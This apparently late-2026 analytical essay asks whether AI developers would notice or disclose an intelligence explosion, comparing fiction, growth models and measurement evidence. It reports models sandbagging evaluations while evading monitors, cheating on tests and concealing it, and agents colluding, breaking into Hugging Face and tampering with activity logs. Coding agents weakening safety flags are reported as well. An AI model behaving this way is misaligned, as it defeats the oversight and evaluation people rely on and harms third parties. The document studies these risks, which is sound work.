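Readers and viewers of these stories know more than the characters do. The narrator of *A Fire Upon the Deep* says that stopping the supply ships is a ruse, and most viewers will suspect Merrinoe's computer within minutes. This difference creates much of the suspense. It also makes characters who ask for more evidence look foolish, because suspicion of the machine is nearly always justified.

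Real monitoring produces false alarms, which can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose a company starts 1,000 training runs in a year and one of them is dangerous. Its alarm goes off for 90 per cent of dangerous runs and 5 per cent of harmless ones. The 999 harmless runs should produce about 50 false alarms. Even if the alarm catches the dangerous run, only about one alarm in 51 is real. An engineer who has investigated 40 alarms and found nothing has good reason to say the next is probably nothing too.

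Making the alarm less sensitive would save her time but make her more likely to miss the dangerous run. Anyone who designs a monitoring system has to choose a balance between false alarms and missed dangers. None of the eleven works shows a developer making that choice, and the characters who act on a suspicion seldom face consequences for a false alarm.

Two of the works come close to telling a story about a false alarm. In *AI 2027*, some of the warnings from OpenBrain's probes are false, which is one reason its leaders hesitate. In Gwern's story, the managers of LevAIthan sensibly restart its analysis in case the alarm is false, but it turns out to be true, and they lose the machine because of the restart. Bostrom's sandbox story mentions a history of mistaken alarmists, but only as a reason for its society to ignore the next warning.

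The same pressure rules out early success in stopping the AI. *Avogadro Corp* would have ended within a few pages if Gary Mitchell had taken away David's servers on the day he first complained. Gwern would have had no story if somebody at MoogleBook had stopped HQU after the reviewer queried its odd results. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* shows that an investigation can hold a reader's attention, but that investigation begins only after Agent-4 has started plotting.

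### Good stories and likely ones

Bostrom named this problem good-story bias in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argues that if people's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films, television and novels, they should expect to overestimate the probability of "those scenarios that make for a good story", because such scenarios feel familiar. In his example, humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with no successor. This might be far more probable than a war in which heroes drive off robot soldiers, but few people would enjoy watching it. He recommends giving more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

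Correcting for the bias as Bostrom suggests should raise the probability of two boring outcomes. In one, an engineer notices a strange score and switches off the run. In the other, a company misses a takeoff completely, and no auditor, detective or suspicious colleague ever works out what happened. The correction therefore doesn't imply that hidden takeoffs are unlikely just because they make good plots. Bostrom thought it might increase the estimate of the total risk of human extinction, but he offered the bias as a conjecture and called the evidence on how people misjudge risks ambiguous.

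In Sergay's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, a set of interviews with Cambridge researchers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, raises a similar worry. He says that a Hollywood film needs a protagonist and a story arc, whereas real events may be less exciting. He fears that people who concentrate on HAL or the Terminator will consider only a small subset of what could happen. The need for a protagonist may explain why detection in stories of hidden takeoff often depends on one person's insight and seldom on a routine weekly check by several people.

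Yudkowsky has a more basic objection to generalizing from fiction. He coined a phrase for the mistake in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, and developed the idea in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). There he argues that correcting for particular distortions is not enough, because a novelist has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can spread probability over many. Even when a character is ignorant, the author has to decide what is true. He illustrates this with an unreadable scene in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent.

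Yudkowsky thinks that fiction distorts people's reasoning mostly before they weigh any evidence. Someone who opens a discussion by asking whether AIs will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has already singled out one possibility from a vast number. Yudkowsky compares this to a claim that takes 100 bits of evidence to identify among 2^100 possibilities, or roughly 10^30. The first 98 bits would narrow these to four, and two more would identify the right one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to get a possibility onto a short list, but a film puts it there without any.

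People can commit the fallacy without believing the film. Yudkowsky describes people who treat *The Terminator* as if it were a historical case from another planet, and he admits to having done much the same. In a discussion of the intelligence explosion, someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, an advanced but not very powerful traveller in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, as evidence that linking brains to computers would not make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

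Eighteen years after the essay, Yudkowsky co-wrote the story of Sable with Soares. They carefully separated its details from their forecast, but his rule still applies to it. Galvanic's alarm stays silent because the two authors decided it should, so its silence isn't evidence about how a real alarm would behave. Readers have to judge their argument that an alarm trained on old concepts may miss new ones without relying on the story.

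Agreement between the stories and the experts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people worked on both. A plot that matches a theory of takeoff may have come from the theorist. Vinge wrote both the essay on the singularity and the novel, Shanahan advised on *Ex Machina*, and Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI before *AI 2027*. In Sergay's interviews, the philosopher Huw Price recalls that Good was a scientific adviser on *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

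### The case for using fiction

Defenders of fiction reply that stories widen the range of futures people consider. Finn (2025), in *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, argues that a storyteller has to ask practical questions about an imagined device, such as whether it needs to be plugged in and what happens if somebody drops toast into it. This "speculative specificity", as he calls it, pushes authors and readers to work out second- and third-order consequences and to ask what else would have to be true for the device to exist. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* reports that a growing number of AI experts want to use fiction in this way.

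Price uses it more modestly. In the same interviews, he explains the danger of giving a powerful machine a badly specified goal with two old stories, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Each story makes the structure of the problem clear in a sentence or two, though neither proves anything about AI.

Finn and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about the value of detail. Finn values it because it forces an author to think a future through. Yudkowsky considers it a burden because each added detail makes a story feel more real but less likely to come true. Both are right about Gwern's story. Its reporting limit is precise enough for a reader to find the loophole. Yet the whole chain of events, including the lucky jump, the web page about paperclips and the flawed cryptocurrency, is much less probable than the simple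 claim that a developer might overlook something important in an average. If a plot needs six independent events, each with an even chance, the chance that all six happen is 1 in 64, or about 1.6 per cent.

Critics can make the opposite mistake and treat a flaw in a plot as a flaw in the idea. Eden complains that sceptics often attack film plots as if they were scientific hypotheses, although he grants that some science fiction has greatly improved understanding of AI's risks. In *The Matrix*, for example, machines farm human bodies for power, and Eden remarks that a body produces no more electricity than a potato. This is an objection to the film's power source, but hardly to the idea that AI could be dangerous.

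The eleven stories give companies a list of possible failures to check for in their own arrangements, but the list has gaps because each story needed a plot. Other methods could fill some of these gaps. Avin (2024) considers workshops, scenarios and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools for exploring the future of AI, provided they are realistic and draw on data. Unlike a novelist, the organiser of a role-play need not tell anyone the truth about the system in advance. She could give the players an ambiguous warning, let them decide whether to stop an expensive project, and make the system harmless in most sessions.

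## Could developers miss an intelligence explosion?

OpenAI is openly trying to build a system that could set off an intelligence explosion. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had an automated "research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues think that the gains from automating research are still too small to start an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that point. Whether a company's own staff would notice an explosion would depend partly on how fast it happened.

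### Old disputes about speed

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design would use each improvement to make further ones, so a single small project could pull far ahead of everyone else in weeks or even hours. He noted that chimpanzee brains are a few times smaller than ours and built on much the same plan, yet only humans have been to the moon.

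Hanson thought intelligence consisted mostly of many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, too many for one team to assemble alone. He expected projects to copy and buy each other's advances, so they would speed up together. Judging by the earlier shifts to farming and industry, he still thought the world economy might come to double every few weeks. But neither of those shifts had let one small group get far ahead of everyone else.

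Christiano's view in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) was closer to Hanson's. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it to transform the economy. He answered the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, so those abilities could arrive suddenly as a by-product. AI developers, by contrast, look for useful abilities at every step, so they should find the intermediate ones.

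If Hanson and Christiano are right, developers will have weaker systems to learn from and rivals to compare themselves with, so a sudden lead would stand out. But if Yudkowsky is right, the system that undergoes an intelligence explosion may be the first of its kind, so developers would have no similar system to learn from.

Progress so far looks more like what Hanson and Christiano expected. Chan and colleagues call it rapid but largely steady. The testing organisation METR publishes a common measure of progress, the length of task an AI can complete, based on how long the task would take a person. According to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, this length grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has since grown about tenfold a year. The acceleration is large, but it took place over years and was visible on a public chart. This record doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose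 argument is about what happens once AI systems do the research themselves.

### The number that decides whether progress accelerates

Yudkowsky compared an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly fewer than one more and grows if it leads to slightly more than one. Automated research has a similar threshold, which depends on a quantity that Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, or r.

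Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Once AI systems do all the research, better software increases research effort, because the same computers can run more AI researchers or cleverer ones. If r is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if r is above 1, it accelerates.

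Chan and colleagues derive this from an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality and E is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β describes how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up only if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

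Their figures come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the ninth takes about two weeks, and all nine take about 17 months. By then progress is ten times faster than at the start, so work that would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five weeks.

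The same equation shows what a developer would see along the way. After t months, the pace is about 19/(19 − t) times the starting pace:

| Months after full automation | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 times |
| 6 | 1.5 times |
| 9 | 1.9 times |
| 12 | 2.7 times |
| 15 | 4.8 times |
| 18 | 19 times |

Quarterly readings would give about six looks in 18 months, which should be enough to notice. But most of the acceleration comes late. At six months, a pace of 1.5 times might pass for a good half-year. A manager who wanted to see the pace double before acting would wait until the fourth reading, and the tenfold mark would then be only five months away. The sixth reading would come after it. (The last row is the least reliable, since the formula gives an infinite pace at 19 months. Chan and colleagues warn that such models break down at extremes.)

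Developers who took weekly readings would have more than 70 of them before the tenfold mark. But a takeoff that lasted one day, like the fastest in fiction, would usually start and finish between two readings.

The estimates of r are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval extends below 1, and in one it runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by how many people wrote papers, which is a crude proxy. Their data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains they credit to software may be due to hardware, which would make their estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low. Nobody has measured r nearly as well as the builders of the first nuclear reactor measured neutrons. They took measurements as they stacked each layer,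 and they knew beforehand roughly which layer would start the reaction.

### What could slow it down

The 17-month figure also omits three of the four frictions that Chan and colleagues consider. It accounts only for the first, diminishing returns, through r.

Limits on computing power and data might also prevent an intelligence explosion. The limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not produce one if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. The supply of internet text is also growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028, although models can learn mathematics and programming by checking their own attempts.

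The third friction is that some tasks will be hard to automate, and there is little evidence about which ones. The last is time, since a large training run can take three months or more.

Frictions slow an intelligence explosion and also make it easier to detect. If a company has to wait three months for each new model, it can use that time to study the old one. But it can also keep improving a finished model with further training, and then it may never have an obviously new system to examine.

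The company's accounts might not show much either. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that models use about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. At that rate, the computers could do the daily work of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. This assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than present ones. If so, the AI researchers could run on machines the company already has, and an auditor like Gene in *Avogadro Corp* would find no unusual orders.

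### What a company can count

Most benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, for AI research test software engineering but leave out choosing what to study. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that companies also track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, how they use their computing power, and how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of people. Companies would also record which important decisions involve AI, and incidents in which an AI system subverts the people supervising it.

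None of these measures is reliable alone, so Chan and colleagues suggest reading them together. For example, a company should worry if it is using AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in research done by AI. A manager who saw only one of those figures might think things were going well.

The same paper defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation might narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs and can help with checking. It might also widen the gap, because there is more work to check and researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge needed to find mistakes in it. In that case, a company would become worse at noticing an explosion as the explosion went on.

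Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Four of them raised the length of task that an AI can complete alone as a key sign to watch. They described a progression from software tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. The group interviewed was small and may be unusual, since only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part.

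Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to choose such signs in advance. Their examples include AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They add that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s. Hardly any characters in the stories have chosen signs to watch for in advance.

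### Doubled success at research tasks

OpenAI has started to publish measurements of this kind. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October its AI agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs models for users.

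OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in ability. Such a change could even hide an improvement. For example, agents might succeed at 80 per cent of easy tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones, which gives an overall rate of 50 per cent if researchers assign equal numbers of each. If a better model raises the two rates to 88 and 28 per cent, and researchers trust it enough to make three-quarters of their requests hard ones, the overall rate falls to 43 per cent even though the agents have improved at both kinds of task.

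Measures of activity can instead overstate the pace of research. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, though they had more computing power to run them on. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to lag behind such figures, because any slow step can hold up the rest. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it ten times faster, the whole job is only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

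In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that popular forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. In his comparison, benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time are 33 times OpenAI's internal figures for matched models, and 41 times Google's. For the best models at the start of September, the benchmark-based estimate is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which works out to about 12 minutes.

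If Naam is right, developers are now more likely to imagine an explosion than to miss one. He also says the internal figures grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. But agents at work may receive vague or impossible tasks, which benchmarks usually exclude, so the internal figures could understate what a model can do with a clear problem. A company whose result could be 12 minutes or 26.7 hours, depending on the method, needs to decide which method it trusts before the results become urgent.

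### Honest mistakes in testing

Testers can underrate a model even when it performs as well as it can, because the test may contain mistakes. This problem gets worse as models improve. If 10 per cent of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes will score about 90 per cent. Later models would score about the same even if they were more capable, so developers would see no progress. They could find the cause only by checking the disputed answers, and few people may be able to do that when the problems are at the edge of human knowledge.

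Models can also appear more capable than they are. Chan and colleagues note in their September paper that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Managers who relied on a model's own account of its experiments could overestimate how close AI research is to automation.

Tests also run out of difficult questions. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original measure took people eight hours or less. A model that completed them all might be able to do tasks that take people ten hours or a thousand. METR has since added longer tasks, but in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the top scores on leading benchmarks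 within two years of the benchmarks' release.

Even when a benchmark is unsaturated, its scores can rank models without showing whether progress is speeding up, a weakness Gregory Lewis (2026) describes in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A higher score usually means a better model, but equal differences in score can represent unequal gains in ability. If three successive models score 60, 70 and 80 per cent, the last step might be a much greater advance than the first, or a much smaller one.

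An intelligence explosion is a change in the speed of progress, so a company could know that every model was better than the last and still miss the explosion by failing to notice that the improvements were getting larger. METR uses hours of work as its measure to try to avoid this problem, since hours have a meaning outside the test. But going from one hour to two may not be as hard as going from 100 to 200. OpenAI's internal figures also depend on hours.

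### Models that hide what they can do

All of these errors can occur even when a model hides nothing. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that models can also mislead their testers, though it doesn't show a model concealing an intelligence explosion.

In 2025, METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release and used another AI to review the model's written reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating, but METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist designed to show whether anything was making the results misleading. METR warned that the approach would need considerable work as models improved.

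The warning was justified. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations, or "sandbag", without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. It was also less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI got these results largely by instructing the model to evade its monitors, and found that it otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than the earlier model. The tests therefore show that Astra can sandbag, but give little reason to think it does so unprompted. Still, because monitors can now miss sandbagging, finding none is weaker evidence of its absence than it was in 2025.

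Many models can also recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best models could distinguish tests from ordinary use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. Test results still have value, but a developer can no longer assume that a model behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is testing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, and gives awareness of evaluations as one reason for caution.

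Cheating is better documented than sandbagging. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes on its cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent, and the models often did not disclose it when asked. Because successful cheating raises a score and sandbagging lowers it, testers who suspect both don't know whether to adjust the result up or down. They may also have little time to investigate. Chris Canal, who runs an evaluation company, told Axios that outside testers used to have about five weeks with a model before its release and now sometimes have five days.

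### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software, with some of their safeguards reduced. The test involved roughly 1,200 agents, according to Chan and colleagues, and each was supposed to work alone. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took private information and tried to tamper with the records of their activity.

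They were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the effort didn't improve their scores. Most already had the answer that OpenAI's grading system required, but wrongly believed the system would also check how they had found it.

People at OpenAI had seen early signs of this. The first message appeared in May, and late that month an internal team saw an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders who dealt with it did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant. Staff repaired the system, which happened to erase the messages. The tests resumed, and the agents soon rebuilt the board.

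OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know at first which model was responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. Its investigators made the connection the next day, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and the company announced it on 21 July. OpenAI therefore took nine days from the break-in, and about eight weeks from its staff's first sighting of the board, to understand what its agents were doing.

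The incident is good evidence that a leading developer can overlook something important for weeks, even when some of its staff have seen part of it. It was not an intelligence explosion, since the agents were trying to pass a test and did not build better successors. They were also not expert conspirators, since they got in each other's way and wrote much of their reasoning in language that people could read.

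OpenAI found further evidence when it went back through the training records. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, attempts to probe the limits of the environment had become more frequent, as had unauthorised communication between agents. Like the punch cards in *The Invisible Boy*, the records showed a trend that nobody had noticed at the time. But OpenAI found some of this behaviour only after using hindsight to improve its monitoring tools, so a more diligent reader might still have missed it in June.

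Testing the agents one at a time, even accurately, would also have underestimated what they could do together. They shared discoveries, divided the work and continued where others had stopped. OpenAI says this let them achieve far more than any single agent might have.

OpenAI responded by adding monitoring and stricter isolation, and by pausing one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its later figures show how a company-wide total can hide a large change. In August it restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and the computing power used for experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent in a week. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, so the total across the training work that OpenAI analysed barely changed.

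The added monitoring also depends on software that agents can edit. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed on 20 October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

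## Would anyone outside the company be told?

A company that recognises an intelligence explosion in its own laboratory has to decide whom to tell, and it could keep the takeoff secret. Most of the stories are little help in understanding this decision, because their developers never know enough to have much to conceal. OpenBrain in *AI 2027* does know enough, and the public learns of Agent-4 only through a leaked memo.

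### Why a company might keep quiet

AI companies have rarely kept models for themselves that were much better than the ones they sold. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives several reasons why this might change. Once a company's systems can do AI research, that may be their most valuable use, and the company has less to gain from selling them to millions of people.

Secrecy would also protect the company from rivals and governments. Rivals who heard about the intelligence explosion might race harder, because the winner could take everything. A hostile state might steal the system, and a company that tightens security against theft will probably say less about what it has. The company's own government might slow the project down, shut it down or nationalise it.

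Alternatively, the government might want the secret kept, since superintelligence would be a huge strategic advantage and large military projects are usually secret. The public would hear nothing, whether the company hid its progress from the government or the two hid it together.

### Workers who cannot leave the building

The post uses a thought experiment to answer the usual objection that hundreds of employees would know and that so many people can't keep a secret. In it, researchers on a secret military project in North Korea cannot leave for years. They take regular polygraph tests, their superiors monitor every conversation, and the news they hear about the rest of the project may be false.

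Few employers could treat people this way without ruining their work. The same measures would be easy to apply to AI workers, which cannot go home. Their employer can store everything they write and easily erase their memory. A handful of senior scientists could direct thousands of them. The company might move its junior researchers to other teams rather than dismiss them, because a mass departure would look suspicious. It might also use AI to search its computers for signs that anyone was planning to tell outsiders.

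This argument assumes that AI workers keep their employer's secrets. The Hugging Face incident suggests that they might expose a project in ways no human employee would. But such an accident would reveal that something had gone wrong, not necessarily how fast the company's research was moving.

### Investors, spies and satellites

Other objections are that a company may need customers to generate training data, that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, and that its data centres are visible from space. The company also has to keep raising money, which is much easier with a famous product.

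The post's author finds these objections reasonable but not decisive. An intelligence explosion might cost anywhere from $70 million to $2 trillion, and the post's main case is $10 billion to $100 billion. Private investors have paid for projects of that size, including the Channel Tunnel ($21 billion in current money) and a $54 billion gas development in Australia. The company could also earn money by selling weaker models or by giving a few trading firms limited access to its best ones.

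The need for new investors now looks like a weaker obstacle. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, more than the top of the post's main range, though it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company planned to sell about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $62.5 billion.

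Satellite pictures would not help much either. Most of the construction would happen before the explosion started, and a data centre that serves customers looks the same from above as one running AI researchers. In principle, an outsider could notice that a company had far more computing power than its customers needed, but they would have to know how efficient the company's model was. Suppose the company has 100 units of computing power and its customers appear to need 80. If it has quietly built a smaller model that serves the same customers with a fifth of the computing power, they need only 16, and 84 units are free for research.

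Foreign spies are probably the hardest to keep out, but a spy agency that learned of an intelligence explosion would have its own reasons to keep the discovery secret.

One commenter on the post replied that the evidence so far points against secrecy, and that if only one or two companies were capable of a breakthrough, governments would know which ones to watch. Events since then partly support this, because the leading companies now publish a good deal about how much of their research AI does, although they choose what to publish.

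### When the truth sounds like hype

An employee might still speak out. The post imagines a researcher announcing online that the intelligence explosion has started and describing what they have just seen. A claim that the company's AI could massively speed up research would sound like the exaggerations people hear every week. A report that the AI had caused real harm might be more convincing. If the explosion lasted only a few months, the public might not make up its mind in time.

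A commenter pointed out that a company could deliberately make this worse by arranging a stream of false leaks, so that nobody would believe the real one. The commenter also thought a whistleblower would need to take proof, such as logs of a model doing research by itself or a large volume of internal correspondence. A later, slightly more hopeful reply advised employees to decide beforehand what they would need to see, whom they would contact and what evidence would convince that person.

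In fiction, the lone insider usually has something close to proof. Merrinoe has an electronic implant from a dead man's body, but scientists wrestle him away from the telephone. A real insider would more likely have charts that colleagues interpret in different ways, so nobody would need to use force to suppress the warning.

### An outsider with inside data

The best evidence on how disclosure works in practice comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the terms. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and measurements from training, and interviewed researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so, unlike the Turing agents in *Neuromancer*, it depended on the company's figures.

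METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as three. In the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) add that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR's best guess was that AI itself was responsible for much of the change. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the increase by October, so without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

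A doubling is a large change, though well short of the tenfold acceleration that Chan, Winter and their colleagues calculate for an intelligence explosion. People outside the company could hardly have seen the doubling. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) explains that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that one of them was an unusual leap and that progress was otherwise as fast as before. That argument fails once the unreleased models are on the chart. The forum post had predicted this difference between the inside and outside views.

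The assessment also shows how an honest insider could mislead people. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence of the overall pace. Anyone who leaked the polls as proof that research was moving 12 times faster would have overstated METR's figure sixfold. Sceptics who rightly called that claim hype would still have been wrong to conclude that nothing was happening.

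### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose where Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

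Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument deserves some weight, because a published recipe for faster research could speed up every company. But the argument becomes stronger as research gets faster, so a company that relied on it would release the least evidence when outsiders most needed it.

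METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Readers also can't settle disagreements among the people who did see the evidence. METR's own team was not unanimous, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic cooperated, and few companies have let outsiders see so much. The case is therefore a poor guide to a company determined to keep its progress secret, which would not invite METR.

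### Two versions of a risk report

METR was able to compare Anthropic's public and private accounts because the company had written two versions of a risk report in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa reports, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

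The public sentence was true of that figure, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

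Anthropic's previous report, from February, had fared worse. In May, METR (2026) judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Among other problems, it relied on a staff survey whose sample size and framing made it weak evidence. Both times, an invited non-profit organisation found the fault.

Outsiders did not learn how close the figure was to two until 5 November, 113 days after the date the review concerns. A delay that long conceals less than four months of progress at the old pace, but it would conceal about three years' worth if progress were ten times faster.

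### A threshold in a prospectus

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic's policy counts the pace as doubled when a year brings as much progress as two years would have at baseline. It must also be plausible that automated research caused a substantial part of the change, and likely that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration. The company can meet the threshold by observing such a doubling or by expecting one. It told investors that it had based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had published a safety document saying that its newest model, Claude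 Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

It makes sense for a company to act on expectations here, because if it waits for benchmark scores to show that progress has sped up, the research behind those scores will already be finished. But outsiders can check an expectation only if they see the forecasts, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

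The company also revised what it told investors about its ability to notice when its research speeds up. On 26 October it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and on 2 November it added that this had already occurred. A leading developer has therefore admitted this in a document where false statements can bring lawsuits, and none of the eleven stories includes such an admission.

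The forum post listed the need for investors as an obstacle to secrecy, and in this case it was. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its risks, and Anthropic had not promised anyone else a statement on that date. But investors who dislike what they read can do little about it, because after the offering a company run by Anthropic's co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust will choose the majority of the board.

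### What the law requires

Officials in the stories often stay ignorant because an AI has deceived them or won them over. ELOPe influences governments, and Agent-5 lobbies them. Real officials could stay just as ignorant without an AI influencing them, because no law clearly entitles them to the figures that METR saw.

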